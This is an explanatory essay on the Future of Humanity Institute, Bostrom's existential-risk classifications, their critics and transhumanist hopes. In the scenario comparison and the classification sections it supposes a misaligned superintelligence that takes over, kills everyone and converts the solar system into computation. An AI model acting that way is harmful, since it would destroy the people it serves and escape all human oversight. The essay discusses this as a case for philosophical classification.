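# Existential risks from future technologies and optimistic transhumanist scenarios

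## The Future of Humanity Institute and its transhumanist origins

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at the University of Oxford, open from 2005 to 2024, that studied threats to humanity and what humanity might become if it survives them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it and directed it until it closed. Much of its work concerned existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its researchers focused mostly on risks from new or future technologies, such as engineered viruses, machines that build objects atom by atom, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them also hoped that the same technologies would lengthen human life and raise human ability far beyond today's levels. People who want to act on that hope call themselves transhumanists, and Bostrom had been organising them for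 seven years before he founded the institute.

The two interests can conflict, because people who fear a technology have a reason to slow it down, while people who expect it to cure ageing have a reason to speed it up.

### Basic concepts

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, ability and well-being. Its most immediate practical concern is human enhancement, which means raising a person's capacities beyond the normal healthy level. A drug that restores a dementia patient's memory is a treatment, but it would be an enhancement if it improved a healthy student's memory. Enough enhancement would produce a posthuman, a being with at least one general capacity, such as intellect or healthspan (years lived in good health), far beyond today's human maximum. A 400-year-old with the body of a 30-year-old would qualify. The term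 does not imply that ordinary humans have died out.

Two hypothetical technologies matter most in this literature. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it functions as the original did. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, describes three steps for uploading. Technicians would first scan the brain, perhaps by feeding thin slices of tissue into automated microscopes. They would then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, they would run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If all went well, the mind would continue as software with its memory and personality intact. Transhumanists disagree about whether the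 original person would survive.

The standard definition of existential risk predates the institute and comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). A risk is endurable if its victims could recover or cope, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently cripple their potential to live the life they aspire to. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Such events belong to the broader category of global catastrophic risk, which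 includes very great worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover.

Probability in this scheme is subjective. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but nobody was certain then. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people can only act on the estimates they have.

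The word "potential" brings transhumanism into Bostrom's definition of existential risk. One of his 2002 categories covers futures in which human life continues but people never become posthuman. An official FAQ from the institute, quoted on LessWrong's *existential risk* page, adds that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. It seems to follow that posthuman descendants could replace the species without a catastrophe, and that a comfortable human world permanently barred from changing would be a catastrophe. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk once used a plainer definition on its website, describing an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire species. A transhumanist and a firm opponent of enhancement can agree on what they are trying to prevent under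 that definition, but may not under Bostrom's.

The remaining two terms concern whose lives count. An impersonal view includes the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. A person-affecting view includes only effects on particular people, here those now alive. Suppose a ban on some dangerous line of research would shorten the lives of a million living people by one year each, and would make it more likely that ten billion people are born in the 23rd century. A person-affecting view weighs the lost years only against whatever protection the ban gives the living. An impersonal view also counts the ten billion, who will often outweigh everything else. The philosopher Derek Parfit had examined person-affecting principles and duties to future generations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When the institute opened, Bostrom was living in Parfit's house in Oxford and collecting the rent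 from the other lodgers, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

### From a mailing list to Oxford

Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 (they coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy). Its conferences, and especially its email list, brought together enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and freezing the dead for later revival. The list leaned libertarian, and the quality of argument varied. Bostrom joined it in the 1990s and later named Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, and Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. Sandberg became one of the first researchers at the Oxford institute, and Hanson, by then a professor, became a research associate.

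In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They wanted to bring together transhumanists of all political views and make the movement more academically respectable, free of what critics called its cultishness. On 2 February, Bostrom (1998) posted a mission statement in *Announcement* whose goals included making transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and raising public awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved. The association's journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Bostrom, by then at Yale, published his 2002 paper on existential risks.

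Concern about catastrophe developed within the transhumanist movement, among people who wanted to reach a posthuman society. The risks were already in the 1998 mission statement, and the founding paper on existential risk appeared in a transhumanist journal, with an abstract that called for a better understanding of the transition "from a human to a 'posthuman' society". The dates do not support reading the institute's later history as one of transhumanists gradually becoming afraid.

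In 2004 Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that promotes the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. Hughes argued for what he called democratic transhumanism, in which governments test enhancements for safety and make sure they reach everyone, not only the rich.

The Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005. Bostrom had heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research at Oxford on the future. Martin gave the university more than £70 million that year, and a small part of it paid for a handful of researchers for three years.

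### The move from enhancement to risk

The fullest record of what those researchers then did is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by one of them. Sandberg describes it as an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It is still good evidence of the order in which the institute took up its subjects, since it cites dated web pages, grants and publications.

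On the first version of its website, in October 2005, the institute promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The institute and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the part on cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Bostrom and Toby Ord, a philosopher who became one of the institute's senior researchers, published a test for bias towards the status quo in debates about enhancement. In May 2007 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap the next year.

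ENHANCE is an imperfect guide to the institute's priorities, though. The institute then had three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to do less relevant work to pay the bills. They delivered what the European grant required and used the security it gave them to pursue the questions they cared about more.

One of those questions concerned catastrophe. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers ranging from asteroid impacts to nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology, and the institute held a conference under the same title. Sandberg treats the conference as a milestone in forming an academic community. AI was only one of several topics. Hughes, the co-founder of the IEET, also attended.

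By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was ending, and Sandberg gives two reasons. Existential risk and AI looked more urgent, and research on them seemed likely to have more effect. The academic debate about enhancement had also largely settled into fairly fixed positions without reaching agreement, so another paper would persuade few people. Both reasons concern where a small group could do the most good with its next year of work, rather than a change of mind about enhancement itself. The end of the European grant in 2008 may also have contributed, but the large donations for work on AI and other catastrophic risks came years after the change of direction, so they cannot have caused it.

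AI became the institute's main focus almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, and its income rose sharply after the book's success. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although the institute never managed to spend a large part of the second grant. New teams worked on biological risks and the governance of AI. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, with desks wherever they would fit. In 2017 its website had a new summary of its purpose, which was to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future".

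The institute's earlier interest in transhumanism declined but did not disappear. Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote on embryo selection for intelligence in 2014, the institute helped to run a second workshop on brain emulation in 2023, and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people could find meaning in a world where technology has solved their practical problems. Sandberg writes that the members were generally optimistic that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities", but adds that losing value or potential on the way is a real danger. The need to survive first linked the institute's transhumanist hopes to its work on existential risk. Bostrom told Ough that *Deep Utopia* did not reflect any new confidence about humanity's chances. The risks had needed attention first, and it now seemed time to explore the good outcomes as well.

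### The closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure on 16 April 2024 to "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg calls this gradual suffocation. His best-known illustration is a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant, already approved by the funder and the university, into the institute's account.

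Oxford has said very little about the closure. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close the institute after such consideration, and recognised the institute's important contribution to the field. Bostrom reports that the university told him it was closing the institute because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

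Former insiders have supplied some of what the university left out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once the institute's administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group in the same faculty with a more conventional academic style, outlasted it. Its survival makes it harder to believe that bureaucratic hostility alone ended the Future of Humanity Institute, though it does not show that the freeze was fair.

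In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, because he had learned that someone else was about to release it. In the email, he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. Critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind the concern for the long-term future. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 a representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the affair had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

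### Who carries on the work

In 2026 several organisations carry on parts of the institute's programme. The most similar to the institute is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012 with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director and studies extinction and collapse across many fields. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) works on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It began as a programme within the institute in 2017, became its largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

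The Future of Life Institute puts more of its effort into grants, conferences and public advocacy on dangerous technologies. Its first round of grants, in 2015, included $1.8 million for researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forethought, a younger research organisation, focuses on the transition to superintelligent AI and studies how to make the future good as well as how to survive.

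The programme's hopeful side is clearest at the Foresight Institute, which promotes ambitious technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology and ways to extend healthy life, and partnered with the Oxford institute on the 2023 workshop on brain emulation. The IEET also still runs a research programme on human enhancement, now with the University of Massachusetts Boston. Two of the Oxford institute's senior people went elsewhere. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, with a very long book on the physical limits of advanced civilisations close to publication.

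## How existential risks are classified

The organisations that carry on the institute's work still classify disasters largely in the terms Bostrom set out in 2002. He sorted risks by scope and intensity, and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A terminal outcome need not kill anybody, since a life sentence is terminal for one person and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Existential risks therefore include both human extinction and a world in which everyone survives with very little left to hope for.

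*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's classification of genocide as a local risk. It points out that people who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, which seems to fit Bostrom's own description of a permanent limit on human potential. A defender can answer that the intention is not enough, since the rest of humanity usually keeps most of its options. This answer seems right for genocides that stayed regional. It would not apply to a genocidal regime with a real prospect of ruling the world permanently, but Bostrom already classifies that as an existential risk.

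### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Within the global and terminal cell Bostrom distinguishes four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life that originated on Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act. He ranked the possible bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

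1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, for example by releasing self-replicating robots the size of bacteria
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity unknowingly lives
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered virus or other organism
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics disaster, such as an accelerator experiment that destabilises empty space itself
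9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He offered the order tentatively, as a starting point for discussion. He left out supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts because he considered them too unlikely to destroy humanity. He also noted that the whole category depends on the assumption that being alive is not worse than never existing. If that is false, as Schopenhauer thought, extinction would not be a disaster.

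In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, so survivors could never rebuild. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, stop technological progress, and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The technical obstacles might also prove too great. Bostrom also lists "dysgenic" pressures, in which people of high intellectual achievement have fewer children and the population becomes less intelligent. He discounted this possibility because IQ scores had been rising for a century and natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. He thought crunches in general were much less likely than bangs.

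A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity is reached, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to become an upload might use their new speed and memory to improve their own mind, with each improvement making the next one easier. They might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed roughly the same, and then stop anyone else from uploading. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could similarly impose its own odd values. Bostrom admits that we must decide what is desirable before we can say exactly which futures are shrieks, but he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable views.

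A whimper is an existential risk in which a posthuman civilisation arises but then gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so a posthuman population could evolve far faster than a biological one. Some minds would spend part of their resources on things with no economic use, which Bostrom calls hobbies, and they would grow more slowly than minds that spent everything on growth. If both groups started with equal holdings, and the hobbyists' holdings grew by 1% a year while the others' grew by 2%, the others would own about a thousand times as much after 700 years. The hobbyists would survive as a negligible minority if property rights held, and would probably die out if those rights failed.

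Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single independent decision-maker at the highest level of organisation, which could tax the non-hobbyists to keep the hobbyists competitive. A democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence would qualify. A singleton could also be dangerous, and Bostrom lists world governments with the wrong aims under both crunches and shrieks.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

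In 2013, Bostrom revised the definition and the classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to drastically and permanently ruin its potential for "desirable future development". The four classes depend on technological maturity, which means having capabilities close to the most that physical law permits. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses permanently, repeatedly collapses and recovers, or levels off. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is very bad and cannot be repaired. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

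The 2013 classes roughly match the 2002 bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, in that order, although some cases change class. A sudden accident that destroyed a mature civilisation would be a bang in the 2002 scheme but subsequent ruination in the 2013 one.

Unlike posthumanity, technological maturity concerns what a civilisation can do rather than what kind of beings exist, so a mature civilisation could have the means to redesign human bodies and minds but decline to use them. This makes the revision look less transhumanist, but Bostrom did not abandon the earlier idea. He wrote in the same article that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, also see little departure from the earlier idea. They read the revised scheme as counting anything short of exploring every option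 and exploiting all available matter as failure.

### Lost potential and lost expected value

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives a simpler scheme that does not mention technology. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He classifies these catastrophes by the outcome that becomes fixed, which can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, meaning "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord uses the phrase "humanity (or our descendants)", so his "humanity" seems to include whatever humans turn into. A gradual and welcome change into posthumans would not be an extinction in his sense.

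*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) develops a more exact definition of existential catastrophe. It starts with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe, because the loss of humanity's potential was permanent from then on. But suppose the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover was a catastrophe, but it also seems odd to call it one if people later escape, because the loss of potential was not permanent.

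"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a "large fraction" of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 20% chance of one worth nothing, for an expected value of 80. A regime then takes over and leaves a 5% chance of escape, which would restore the original prospects. The expected value falls to 4 (5% of 80), so the takeover destroys 95% of it and is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If the chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 4 units are lost too, and humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe.

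Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that they mean objective probabilities, which the definition requires. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that life starts easily and that civilisations tend to die later on. If expected value depended on what people believe, finding a fossil on Mars could cause an existential catastrophe just by making people more pessimistic. If the probabilities are objective, people would learn about their prospects from the discovery, but it wouldn't make those prospects worse.

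If humanity escapes from the regime, the expected value jumps from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an example, since it may have made the expected value of the planet's future much greater. Cotton-Barratt's forum post *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause* suggested some practical aims that don't require anyone to become posthuman, such as governments that plan for the long term, or a shift in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering.

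In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that the definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent if "potential" is interpreted in the best way, though she does not claim to have proved it. If she is right, Ord's two definitions differ mainly in how much they leave to the reader. The expected-value version shows more clearly that anyone applying it has to supply a theory of value, a set of probabilities, and a figure for what counts as a "large fraction".

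### Five scenarios compared

Five hypothetical cases make the differences between the schemes easier to see. In the first, an engineered pandemic kills every human being. In the second, civilisation collapses, and the few million survivors live by foraging and never rebuild. In the third, a tyranny rules the world for as long as humanity lasts. In the fourth, the world is peaceful, rich and free, but a worldwide ban on human enhancement never lapses. In the fifth, a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) takes over, kills everyone, and turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem.

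| Scenario | Bostrom, 2002 | 2013 revision | Ord, 2020 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction | Catastrophe if the future had high expected value |
| Collapse without recovery | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse | Catastrophe on most theories of value |
| Permanent tyranny | Crunch or shriek | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia | Catastrophe |
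| Ban on enhancement | Crunch | Unclear | Probably none of the three | Depends on the value of enhancement |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Bang or shriek | Human extinction or flawed realisation | Extinction | Catastrophe unless the machine's future has great value |

The pandemic is an existential catastrophe under all three lists of classes if it kills everyone. If one person in a hundred survived and their descendants rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom's classes describe outcomes, but most entries on his lists are causes, and one cause can have several outcomes. For example, a nuclear war might end in a bang, a crunch or a recovery.

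Cremer and Kemp think the line between existential and global catastrophic risks is too uncertain to set priorities by, since nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course. They would ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what routes, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. Ord partly takes this approach with his category of risk factors, which are conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. Cremer and Kemp would like the field to give these more attention.

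Collapse is also harder to classify if the survivors farm. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord uses "collapse" only for a permanent return to life without agriculture. On that reading, a world of farming villages that never industrialised would not count as a collapse, although it would still be a crunch in the 2002 scheme and permanent stagnation in the 2013 one.

How Bostrom's schemes classify the tyranny depends on when it begins. It is a crunch if it stops humanity from becoming posthuman, and a shriek if it arises in a posthuman world or creates one on its own narrow terms. Ord's scheme classifies it the same way whenever it begins, since civilisation is intact but terrible in either case. His classification is more natural for anyone who cares mainly about how people live under the regime.

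The schemes differ most over the ban on enhancement. In 2002 Bostrom defined a crunch as the permanent loss of the chance to become posthuman while human life continues, and the ban fits this definition exactly. Its place in the 2013 scheme is less clear. If the ban holds back technology generally, it causes stagnation. If it allows everything except changes to people, the world might reach technological maturity, and the classification then depends on whether a mature civilisation of unenhanced humans is so badly flawed that it counts as a catastrophe. Ord describes a dystopia as having "little or no value", which hardly fits a peaceful and free society, but someone who thinks most of humanity's potential is posthuman could still say that the ban destroys that potential.

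Under the expected-value definition, people with different values can classify the ban on enhancement in opposite ways. Suppose an unenhanced future is worth 1 unit and, without the ban, there is an even chance of an enhanced future instead. A transhumanist who values the enhanced future at 10 units expects 5.5 units before the ban and 1 unit after it, a loss of about 82%. Someone who values it at 1.1 units loses about 5%. Someone who considers it worthless expects 0.5 units before the ban and 1 unit after it, and might well call the ban a eucatastrophe. If there is an even chance that people will soon lift the ban and recover their old prospects, the transhumanist's loss falls to about 41%.

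Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the bangs and the shrieks. Everybody dies, which suggests a bang, but the machine is itself intelligent and originated on Earth, so a kind of intelligent life continues. He adds in a note that a superintelligence that merely held humanity back would produce a shriek, unless it was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. In Ord's scheme, the scenario is an extinction as long as the machine is not one of humanity's "descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition requires only a judgement of how much value the machine's future contains, so the machine itself doesn't need to be classified. If it filled the solar system with computation and nobody was there to enjoy anything, that future would presumably have almost no value.

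### The transhumanist aim in the definitions

Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, humanity suffers an existential disaster if it never becomes posthuman, however well people live. He therefore argues that people should not blame technology for the greatest existential risks. In his view, a humanity that never developed technological civilisation would already be in a crunch, meaning that it survives but can never become posthuman, and only technology offers any chance of avoiding disaster. This conclusion follows only because of how he defines the terms. Someone who thinks a permanently low-technology world could be good has no reason, on this argument, to see it as a catastrophe.

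The 2013 definition has a similar consequence, with maturity in place of posthumanity. Under either definition, reducing existential risk means trying both to prevent extinction and to ensure that advanced technology eventually arrives. The second aim is a large part of what transhumanists already want.

Bostrom's 2002 paper also considers the possibility that a posthuman world would be desirable partly because people alive today get to live in it. If so, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a "shriek", because nearly everyone now living would have died first, unless life extension or freezing had saved them. Bostrom leaves open whether "desirable" should have this meaning.

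Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so on his definition failing to reach a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. Their own definition instead requires an event that lowers expected value. If enhancement turns out to be too difficult and a posthuman future never arrives, there may be no such event. A permanent ban on enhancement is an event and could still qualify. Their definition seems better because people who disagree about transhumanism can agree on which events would destroy the future while arguing separately about which hopes to pursue.

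### Criticisms and replies

In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp welcome the study of human extinction but object to the outlook that has dominated it, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They trace it to belief in transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise total well-being, which favours very large populations of happy beings. Strong longtermism is the view that people should sometimes choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future, even at the expense of those now alive.

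Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold any of these views, let alone all three. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. In another survey, fewer than a quarter of the philosophers surveyed identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may still be true, but they object that a small group with wealthy donors is defining a danger to everyone in terms that most people would reject.

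Cremer and Kemp's most effective example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definitions put this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp say that the field therefore treats the two as morally equal. That goes too far, because one catastrophe can be much worse than another. But for someone who expects an enormous posthuman future, the two are almost equally bad. If the sustainable society is worth one unit and a civilisation spread across many galaxies is worth a million, stagnation loses 99.9999% of the achievable value and extinction loses 100%.

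Cremer and Kemp apply this criticism to Ord as well, even though he leaves the meaning of "potential" open. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", an extended collective discussion about which future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They also point out that the last chapter of Ord's book discusses expansion into space at length, and suggest that his neutral wording hides values that Bostrom states openly.

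The objection that this definition is circular is reasonable for borderline cases. Nobody can decide whether a permanent ban on enhancement destroys humanity's potential without deciding what enhancement is worth. Circularity is much less of a problem for a pandemic that kills everyone, because it closes off almost every future that anybody might choose after reflection.

Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are and what contributes to them, while a separate inquiry addresses whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. This separation would at least prevent some confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of existential risk as an estimate of extinction risk, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means.

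But a definition that covers only extinction leaves out the permanent tyranny, which almost everyone would want to prevent. If it refers strictly to *Homo sapiens*, the species that Cremer and Kemp want the field to study, then a voluntary and happy change into posthumans also counts as extinction, which transhumanists would dispute. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers could begin by specifying dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. Such a list would include the tyranny and probably leave out the ban on enhancement, so it would be quite close to Ord's.

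A harsher criticism concerns the origins of these ideas. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday* deals mainly with the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. According to DAIR's page on the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of the motivation for the race has its roots in eugenics. They also argue that developers use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

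Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. The first began with Francis Galton and tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Supporters of the second wave deny any link with the discriminatory attitudes of the first, but Gebru and Torres think those attitudes survived.

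Bostrom's 2002 list gives this charge some support. It includes, as a possible existential risk, the prospect that intelligent people will have too few children, which was a central worry of the first eugenicists. But Bostrom dismissed this risk within a few sentences, and nothing else in the classification depends on it. In the same passage, he described genetic engineering as a choice for parents, whereas the first eugenicists tried to stop people they called unfit from having children at all.

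The larger problem with the argument is that the history of a group of movements cannot show whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, or whether that would be bad. That history can give people a reason to examine closely who would gain from a proposed remedy, particularly when companies describe building a dangerous technology as a way to keep humanity safe.

The most important reply to both papers is that many people who want no posthuman future still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord offers several. An existential catastrophe could make people now alive suffer and die. It would prevent future people from living good lives, including ordinary human ones. It would waste the sacrifices of earlier generations, to whom the living may owe a debt that they can repay only by passing the benefits on. It would show that humanity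 as a whole lacked prudence, and it might remove the only rational beings in the universe. None of these reasons depends on enhancement. Cremer and Kemp largely accept the point and cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of births.

This reply justifies work on pandemics and nuclear war. It gives much weaker support to the claim that permanent stagnation is a catastrophe, which still depends on how much better a technologically advanced future would be.

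Not everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. The reviewer describes the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. Some lives not worth living will certainly be created if humanity continues, so some defenders of the asymmetry conclude that a peaceful extinction, for example through worldwide sterilisation, would be better. They would still regard a permanent dystopia as terrible, so the reviewer thinks that more moral views agree on preventing dystopia than on preventing extinction. However, the likely causes of extinction are not peaceful, and an engineered virus that killed eight billion people would be a horror on nearly any view. To welcome it, a defender of the asymmetry would have to hold that the miserable lives it prevented outweighed the deaths, and the reviewer notes that some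 could argue this.

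## What the optimistic scenarios promise

Whether a permanent halt to progress would be a catastrophe depends on how good a posthuman future would be. Transhumanists have described that future at length. They hope for much longer healthy lives, greater intelligence and emotional range, the option of living as an emulated mind, and material abundance. Some of these hopes come with dates and figures, while others rest on a general argument that something very good probably lies beyond present human experience.

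Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) makes exploring posthuman life the core value of transhumanism. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy, and Bostrom thinks humans may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking clearly. On this theory, a posthuman experience could already be among your values, even though you cannot yet imagine it.

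Bostrom attaches three conditions to the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. Wide access means that ideally everyone should have the chance to become posthuman. He argues that creating new posthumans would not make up for existing people missing that chance, just as replacing all six billion living people with similar ones would not make up for painlessly killing them. Because about 150,000 people die every day, he sees wide access as a reason to move as fast as possible, other things being equal.

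The case for speed assumes that speed does not raise the risk of extinction. Bostrom calls global security the transhumanist project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" and says that humanity must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost". Taken literally, this would justify delaying for centuries to reduce the risk slightly, which is hard to reconcile with his urgency about the people who die each day. The paper does not specify how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify.

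### Longer healthy life

Transhumanists want to extend healthspan, not to add years of illness at the end of life. Bostrom (2002), in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, compares ageing to a dragon that eats 100,000 people a day. He estimates that ageing kills roughly the same number, or two thirds of all people who die. In the fable, most people have come to accept the dragon as natural, and spending related to it takes up a seventh of the economy. Engineers eventually kill it with a missile, and the king bitterly regrets that they did not start years earlier. Bostrom concludes that we have the same reasons to end ageing as the people in the fable have for killing the dragon.

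The conclusion depends on how close the analogy is. In the fable, old people are as vigorous as the young until the dragon takes them, so killing it gives them healthy years with no medical side effects. Someone who thinks society benefits when older generations make way for younger ones would also say that ageing, unlike the dragon, does some good. Bostrom concedes that the survivors may face overpopulation and will have to reorganise their society, but he leaves those problems to them.

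The fable also contains a case for caution. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist reports that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years, during which the dragon would eat about 146 million. The king orders another week of checks. If every life counts equally, he is right as long as the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

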